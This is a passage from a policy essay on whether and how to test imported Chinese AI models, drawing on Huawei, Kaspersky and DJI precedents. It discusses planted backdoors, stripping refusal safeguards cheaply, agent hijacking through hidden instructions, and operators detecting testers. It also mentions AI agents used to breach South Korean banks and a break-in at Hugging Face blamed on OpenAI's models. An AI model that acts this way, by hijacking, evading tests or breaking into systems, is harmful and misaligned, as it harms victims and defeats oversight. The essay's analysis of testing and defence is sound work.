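The United States had already put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. It also listed Huawei's British subsidiary, which owned the centre, so the inspectors had trouble obtaining some of their tools. Huawei coped by using up stockpiles and replacing American parts, often with chips it had designed itself. So on May 15, 2020, the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology.

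NCSC concluded that the new rule would damage the inspections in two ways. First, it appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to its own inspection centre. Second, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, which Washington could easily restrict next, or make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. If Huawei made chips without American technology, the inspectors would face unfamiliar equipment built in a hurry with untested tools, and gaining confidence in it would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

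On July 14, 2020, the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The NCSC advised against removing Huawei equipment from all British networks at once, because rushing to replace it would be more dangerous than leaving it. It also wanted to allow new Huawei fibre-broadband equipment for a short period, because only one other supplier was ready.

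According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre kept operating after Huawei moved it in November 2020 into a separate company that was not on the Entity List. It evaluated 24 products in 2020 despite the pandemic. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities the centre reported, but the overall quality of Huawei's software did not improve.

Huawei found a way round the legal obstacle within six months, so the redesign better explains a permanent ban. The American sanctions meant that the inspectors' ten years of knowledge about Huawei's equipment would be much less useful for its next products. Politics probably mattered too, as the Trump administration had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, and 38 Conservative members of parliament had voted in March 2020 to force its removal. The change in policy was not prompted by any new finding from the inspectors.

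### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried to win trust by inviting inspection. In 2017 the American government told federal agencies to remove the company's software. Kaspersky then opened a transparency centre in Zurich, and later others elsewhere, where governments and business customers could examine its source code and updates, and compile the code to compare it with the released product. It also moved much of its customers' data processing to Switzerland.

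The Commerce Department nonetheless announced on June 20, 2024, that it was prohibiting Kaspersky from selling its security software in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). It was the first final decision under the ICTS rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. The ban on new deals took effect on July 20, and Kaspersky had to stop updating existing customers' software at the end of September.

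The department's argument was mainly about access. Antivirus software works in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) explains that the department therefore reasoned that some Kaspersky employees could see sensitive American data and might help the Russian government spy. The department decided that no safeguard would be enough.

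Kaspersky replied that the decision "unfairly ignores the evidence" of its openness. But visitors to Zurich could check only existing code and updates, not what Kaspersky might send next or what the Russian government might order it to do.

When Kaspersky left the American market that September, its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus product. Some customers said they had received no warning. Kaspersky presumably wanted to keep them protected, but it could have used an update to install something harmful.

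### Removing Huawei and ZTE from American networks

The United States did not try to inspect Huawei's equipment as Britain had. In 2012, the House intelligence committee considered inspections for both Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE, but concluded that testing could not reliably find flaws hidden by a skilled insider. The largest American carriers mostly avoided the two companies, but many small rural carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap.

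A law signed in March 2020 created a programme to pay smaller carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved costs of $4.98 billion. The FCC could therefore pay most carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs, and some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks.

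In December 2024, Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. Few carriers had finished by then. Each was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but the commission had granted many extensions. For nearly five years, much of the equipment kept carrying calls while the government, which considered it a national security threat, paid to remove it.

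Under the programme, officials need to verify only who made the equipment, whether the carrier has removed it and whether the costs are genuine. Nobody has to show that a particular device is dangerous, and the officials' questions are much easier to answer than those the inspectors faced in Banbury.

### DJI drones

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the drones that Americans fly, including many owned by police forces and farmers. In 2019 the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, tested drones DJI had made for government users and found no major problem with data leaks. That result covered only those drones and the software on them at the time.

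In December 2024, Congress gave the national security agencies a year to audit DJI's products. If none did, the FCC would have to add DJI to its list of equipment it may not approve for sale. No agency completed an audit, so DJI faced a ban without having failed a test. In December 2025 the FCC went further and, citing security risks, added new models of all foreign-made drones to the list. Owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could still sell models the FCC had already approved. As with the telecoms programme, the rule came after Americans had bought many of the products, but this time the government did not pay to replace them.

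### Comparing telecoms code with model weights

A model's weights have no readable source code. An inspector in Banbury could point to the line that made a safe function run an unsafe one and tell Huawei to change it, but nobody can do that with Qwen. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the training program, which most developers withhold. Even with both, an inspector who repeated the training on thousands of chips would be unlikely to get exactly the same weights, because small differences in timing and rounding add up. Inspectors therefore have to test the model's behaviour and scan its weights, which can find some planted backdoors but not all.

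It is much easier, however, to check that a copy of a model is identical to the file a laboratory tested. Software can calculate a hash, a short code that identifies a file's contents, from a file of any size. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes. A hospital can compare its copy with the tested one in minutes, while the Huawei centre needed years to link the code it had read to the equipment in use. One laboratory's results can apply to every copy of the same file. But many users run compressed copies, which have different hashes and may behave slightly differently, and customers of a hosted service have no file to check.

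A test result stays valid for a downloaded copy of Qwen because Alibaba cannot force an update on it, whereas Kaspersky could replace the software on a customer's computer overnight. But many users will switch to newer models. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each important product at least every two years, and an AI developer may release several new generations in that time.

Derivative models make it harder to act on what inspectors find. The Huawei centre sent its reports directly to the phone companies, which knew what they had bought and where they had installed it. If a laboratory found a backdoor in a Qwen model, it could warn the public, but it would have no list of the companies that had modified the model or built it into a product. Replacing a model usually costs far less than replacing a base station, but someone first has to find out where the model is being used.

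## Arguments for and against testing imported models

The inspectors in Banbury knew that phone companies would use their reports to decide what to install and how to protect it. Proposals to test imported AI models often don't say who would use the results or what they would decide, so two people who both want Washington to "test Chinese models" may want quite different policies.

### What a test could be for

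Tests can help buyers decide for themselves which model to use. A hospital choosing between Qwen and an American model, for example, could learn how often each one follows instructions hidden in a referral letter. A government can also use test results to decide what its own agencies may buy, or what anyone in the country may use. It can also test a rival's models solely to learn how far the rival has progressed.

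The purpose of a test affects how the laboratory should run it. To track a rival, the laboratory should get the best performance it can out of each model, with any outer safeguards switched off. A buyer needs results for the version on sale, set up as the buyer will run it. A test for market entry also needs a pass mark, and its mistakes do more harm. If a harmless model fails, everybody loses a tool, and if a dangerous one passes, it appears to have official approval.

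The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI only some of this work. According to NIST, CAISI must evaluate Chinese models, look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in them, and assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign systems and the state of international competition. These tasks amount to tracking China's progress and informing buyers. NIST's list does not include deciding which models may enter the market.

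Congress has been interested mainly in tracking China's AI capabilities. An appropriations act for fiscal 2026 gave NIST $10 million to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's leading models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6275* (2025), a bipartisan bill, would have the Commerce Department report on those capabilities every year.

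Government buyers have mostly relied on the developer's name instead of test results. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). This gave civilian agencies a DeepSeek ban too, though by order and not by statute. DeepSeek's poor results in CAISI's tests, published a year earlier, may have influenced the decision. But a ban on a developer also covers its next model, however well that model does in tests.

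### What a gate needs

Radio equipment testing shows what a test needs to control entry to a market. Before a company can sell a new phone in the United States, a laboratory has to measure its radio emissions. The laboratory tests a particular design, identified by its own number. The government can enforce the rules because phones pass through customs and shops. The measurement detects the harm that the rules are meant to prevent, and the rules set a limit and ban the sale of any phone that exceeds it.

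Imported AI meets these conditions to very different degrees, depending on how it arrives.

| Condition | Hosted app | Published weights | Renamed derivative in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable object | Weak: the operator can change the model at any time | Strong: a hash identifies the exact file | Weak: buyers may not know the base model, and the vendor keeps changing it |
| Point of control | Strong: app stores, payments and network blocking | Weak once the file is public | Fairly strong: the vendor is often a domestic company |
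| Measure that detects the harm | Audits can trace data, but answers may change | Good for hijacking and censorship, poor for backdoors | Good for the product's own job, poor for inherited backdoors |
| Threshold | Possible for data handling | No agreed pass mark | Possible for each use |
| Consequence | Removal or blocking | Warnings, or removal from large websites | Lost contracts or a ban on sales |

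The government can enforce a decision about a hosted app but has trouble knowing what it has tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. A chatbot's operator could similarly recognise a government tester's account and send its questions to a better-behaved model. Testers can use ordinary accounts and repeat their tests without notice, but they still can't see what other customers receive. Most concerns about these apps involve data, so an inspector with the legal power to demand records, as South Korea's privacy commission had, will learn more than one who sends prompts.

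Published weights have the opposite problem. The laboratory can identify the file exactly, but, as Khawam points out, developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. The US government could order Hugging Face and the large cloud companies to remove a model that failed, if the order survived the legal challenges it would certainly face. People could still get the file from ModelScope or from anyone who already had a copy.

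Some of the obvious measurements also give a regulator little information about published weights. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees reported that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A regulator that approved the model because it refused dangerous requests would be relying on a safeguard that a criminal could remove for a few thousand dollars. Hall argues more generally, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that open weights show the limits of safeguards that the developer controls.

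Agent hijacking is a better candidate for a pass mark, since the user is usually the victim and has no reason to remove the model's defences. If the rule is that attackers must succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, a laboratory needs 299 independent attempts that all fail to be 95% confident that a model meets it, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99<sup>n</sup> is below 0.05. That many attempts is practical, but the result holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. None of the published attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, but CAISI's automated system could invent new ones that did, so the choice of attacks may matter more than the pass mark.

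The right pass mark also depends on the model's job. An agent might read 80,000 messages a day, of which one in a thousand contains an attack. If 1% of those 80 attacks succeeded, attackers would hijack the agent almost once a day (80 × 0.01 = 0.8). That might be tolerable if the agent could only draft replies for a person to check, but it would be disastrous if the agent could issue refunds or change passwords.

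A renamed derivative is easier to control than the original weights because somebody sells it. A regulator could order Anysphere, an American company, to stop selling Composer 2, but it would first have to learn that the product contained a Kimi model. It also couldn't test every derivative, since Hugging Face was gaining about 200 derivatives of Qwen alone each day in August. Any workable testing requirement would have to apply to products in particular uses and leave most modified models alone.

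### Is it coherent to restrict chips and admit models?

Officials tend to defend the chip controls and the open market for models separately, so the case for combining them has to draw on both arguments. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China described chips as one of the "key chokepoints" in AI. The committee argued that China's weakness in chipmaking equipment leaves it with weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and models that lag behind. If that is right, denying China chips limits what it can build, and a country can do this while still importing Chinese models.

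The comparison with furniture understates the case for allowing downloads, because buying furniture pays the factory, whereas Airbnb told Congress that it had paid no Chinese developer for its models. The Chinese military can use Qwen whether or not Airbnb does, so an American ban would take nothing away from the military. The Trump administration officials who resisted stricter measures had this kind of trade-off in mind when they worried that those measures would harm innovation.

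The opposing argument is that using a model helps its developer even when nobody pays for it. Programmers who learn to work with Qwen write tools for it, publish improvements and recommend it to their next employer. Popularity helps the developer raise money and attract staff, and some users later subscribe to its hosted service. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the strategy as combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the hawkish Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition, as it had in other industries.

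Other critics focus on how the models were made. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told Congress in April that China's shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors push it to compete "through illegitimate means". Mahmood (2026) covers both theft and subversion of American AI. On this view, a company that adopts a distilled model helps its maker profit from copying and undercuts the American laboratory that did the original work.

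The direct financial reward seems modest so far. The seven Chinese models in OpenRouter's top ten processed 125 trillion tokens in a week. Menlo Ventures estimated that companies pay an average of $0.13 per million tokens to use open models. At that price, the week's usage would cost about $16 million, or $850 million over a year. This is a rough estimate, and American hosting companies would keep much of the money.

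American companies sell Chinese developers chips and training data. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter. The House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms, which prepare examples for training, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. It would be odd to block free downloads of Chinese models because they reward the developers, while allowing Americans to sell those developers training data.

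Whether the policy is coherent depends mainly on its aim. If Washington wants to limit the computing power available to the Chinese military, allowing downloads of Chinese model weights does little to undermine the chip controls. If it wants to keep Chinese companies from becoming the world's default supplier of AI, importing their models conflicts with the export controls, because American users help those companies become that supplier. Hosted services fit badly with either aim because they give the developer revenue and data. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Safety tests can't settle this dispute, because passing them doesn't reduce the dependence a Chinese model creates.

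### If a pass cannot rule out a backdoor

The most common technical objection to testing is that no laboratory can show that a model has no backdoor. This is correct, as the experiments on hidden triggers showed, so a pass doesn't prove that a model is safe. Testing is still useful because a laboratory can find that a model is easy to hijack or writes worse code for Tibetan customers, and a buyer can act on those findings.

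The greater danger is that people read too much into a passing result. Huawei announced that a British report critical of the company confirmed the absence of backdoors, and an AI developer would be tempted to make similar claims. A useful test report would include the hash of the tested file, the attacks and languages covered, an expiry date, and whether anyone had searched for backdoors and how.

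Security hawks argue that where a hidden flaw would be catastrophic, the government should exclude models from an adversary's companies without waiting for proof. The House chairmen write that a company adopting a model also brings in the influence and priorities of the people who trained it. Exclusion is reasonable for a missile programme, where a mistake would do enormous damage and the department can afford a substitute. The case for it is much weaker for a chatbot that suggests restaurants. The chairmen's argument also applies to every developer, including American ones, unless they can show why Beijing's influence over a particular model creates a particular danger.

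Open-source developers object on more practical grounds that nobody may be willing to submit a free model for testing. Moonshot might decide that American approval was not worth the trouble. A volunteer who compresses Kimi to fit on a laptop has no compliance department and earns nothing from the work. Waiting for test results could also harm defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, the same month CAISI published its assessment of the model. If American companies had been forbidden to run GLM-5.2 until the assessment was finished, Hugging Face might not have had it in time.

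### Criminals abroad: the South Korean bank breaches

Import rules can do little about people who disobey them, as shown by a series of attacks on South Korean banks that came to light on September 30, 2026. The attacks reached at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Shinhan Bank alone reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

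Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that uses AI to find weaknesses in a network and plan how to break in. Security companies sell similar tools to clients who want to test their own defences. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that CrowdStrike said the attacker had run ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and had also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code. Grok and Claude Code are American products, so only some of the attacker's tools were Chinese. CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who was after money. A week after the breaches became public, the police still didn't know whether they were looking for one person or a group.

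The House chairmen call South Korea "an early warning". It is a warning about what attackers can do with cheap models, but it doesn't support import tests as the remedy. If Seoul had required every foreign model to pass a test before Korean companies could use it, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 might both have failed. The attacker could still have downloaded them, and the banks would have been just as exposed. There is also no sign that any bank was vulnerable because it had used a Chinese model.

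Testing could also have given banks an early warning. On September 17, thirteen days before the breaches came to light, CAISI named GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Banks that took this as a warning could have hurried to fix known flaws, though two weeks is a short time for a large bank. South Korea's financial authorities are now considering relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside ones so that banks can use more AI in their defence, a change in the opposite direction from an import barrier.

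### Risky American models

A test based on origin would also have missed the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because the models responsible came from OpenAI. Members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill on advanced AI. Both proposals responded to the behavior of American models.

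Supporters of tests by origin can reply that governments often scrutinize suppliers from hostile countries more closely without claiming that all other suppliers are safe. Beijing can pressure Alibaba in ways it can't pressure OpenAI. That justifies an additional check on who controls the developer, but not skipping the hijacking test for American models, because criminals can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email wherever the agent was trained.

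### Equal treatment under trade law

If the United States required tests for Chinese models but not for comparable French or American ones, it would have trouble keeping its promises as a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which China also belongs. WTO members promise not to treat one member's goods or services worse than another's. They also promise to treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones, and to do the same for services in the sectors they have agreed to open, which for the United States include most computer services. Members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service, but the United States would have this trouble in either case.

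The US government could argue that the models aren't comparable because the Chinese ones carry a risk of state interference. In a 2001 case about France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a health risk can make two otherwise similar products different. The government would need evidence about the models themselves to use that reasoning, and the testing is weakest at providing that evidence.

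More probably, it would rely on the national security exceptions, which let a member take steps it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be marked as made in China. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which hasn't had enough judges to hear cases since 2019, largely because Washington blocked appointments, so the ruling never took effect.

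A Chinese victory at the WTO would therefore be unlikely to stop an American testing rule. The practical risk is retaliation, which even a labelling requirement can provoke. After the WTO ruled against American country-of-origin labels on beef and pork, Canada and Mexico won permission to impose about $1 billion a year in tariffs, and Congress repealed the labels in 2015. In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule might lead to a similar dispute.

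China's embassy in Washington responded to the disclosure idea by saying that Beijing firmly opposes politicising trade and technology, and that such measures would hold back AI development worldwide. China's own filing system weakens this complaint, because it has kept many foreign models out of public products. But Alibaba and DeepSeek have to go through that system too, so Beijing's objection is stronger against an American test for Chinese models alone than against one that covers all models.

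### The House committees' twelve recommendations

The House committees' November report makes 12 recommendations, which aim to build American alternatives, find out which models are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. One of the 12 is to evaluate Chinese models systematically, so even these critics don't expect testing to be enough on its own.

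Bot Mutiny proposes that federal agencies, and contractors doing federal work, be allowed to use a Chinese model only under a narrow waiver, and that operators of critical infrastructure be barred from using one for high-risk functions. These rules would go well beyond the DeepSeek bans because they would also cover Qwen and Kimi. They would be simple to administer if agencies knew which products contained Chinese models, but often they don't.

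The committees address that gap with a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", which IANS describes as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. Software companies already produce similar lists of the components in their programs. The value of such lists became clear in December 2021, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in many products, and companies spent weeks working out where they had it. For an AI product, the list would show the base model and its version, how the vendor changed it, what data the vendor used and who hosts the model. The vendor would have to update the list whenever it changed the model.

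Composer 2's bill of materials would have named Kimi from the first day. If a laboratory later found a backdoor in that version of Kimi, Anysphere's customers would know they had to act. That would be a large improvement. However, each vendor depends on the honesty of the one before it. Engineers can catch some false entries by comparing weights, but not reliably after distillation. Even so, a bill of materials seems the most useful of the proposals, because purchasing rules, warnings and tests of derivatives all work better with one.

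To help American developers compete, the chairmen also asked the administration to give companies that make open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights, and Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) argues for making safer open-weight models a national priority. Better American models would reduce dependence on China without taking anything away from users. They wouldn't solve the South Korean problem, since a criminal can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

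### Publicising the risks

A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would inform buyers instead of banning models. It aims to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This avoids most of the difficulties of restricting access, because the government does not need a way to block downloads or legal power over them, and buyers who disagree with the warning can ignore it.

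Warnings about imported models would work only if people believed them, and a government that promotes one group of products while warning against their competitors will seem to be trying to boost sales. Lutnick's boast about American dominance made CAISI's first DeepSeek report look like part of such an effort. The government could address this by publishing the same measurements for American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, including those on which the Chinese models do better. Warnings also reach only people who know which model they are using. Most of Cursor's customers would have had no reason to read a notice about Kimi in March 2026.

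### Limits by use and one test for all

Buyers can also restrict how a model is used according to the harm a failure would cause. A water company could let any model summarise customers' complaints, but allow only closely vetted ones to recommend chemical doses, with an engineer approving each change. This approach makes sense because a company can limit the damage a backdoor could do even though nobody can rule one out. Uses that fall between these two examples are harder to judge. A model that summarises maintenance records does not control any equipment, but an engineer who relies on its summary might miss a failing pump.

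The committees would consider both use and origin, and keep only Chinese models out of the riskiest functions. Applying the same tests to every model in those functions would also catch a badly secured American model and be easier to defend at the WTO, but it would cost more, and small American developers would bear some of that cost. The two approaches can be combined. The water company could require every model to pass the same hijacking test for the job, then check separately whether a hostile government could pressure its developer. Keeping the two checks separate would at least show whether a model had failed a test or been excluded because of its owner.

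None of these measures stops a dangerous model from becoming public. Open weights can be held back only before publication, while the developer still has the sole copy. Beijing, not Washington, has control at that stage for a Chinese model. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts expected China's rules to change as it weighed the security risks of open weights against its innovation strategy. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, so at least one developer will accept a short wait.

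An agreement between the two governments to test the most capable models before release would therefore affect attackers in a way that import rules can't. Some American legislators seem to be preparing for one. A House spending draft in spring 2026 included work that would lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements", according to The Star. Both sides would be reluctant to share unreleased weights, because early access to a rival's best model is valuable intelligence. Instead, each could test its own developers' models and share the results. If a model's weights were then published, outsiders could check those results. Japan's institute did a similar check on GLM-5.3 and obtained a score close to the one Z.ai had reported.
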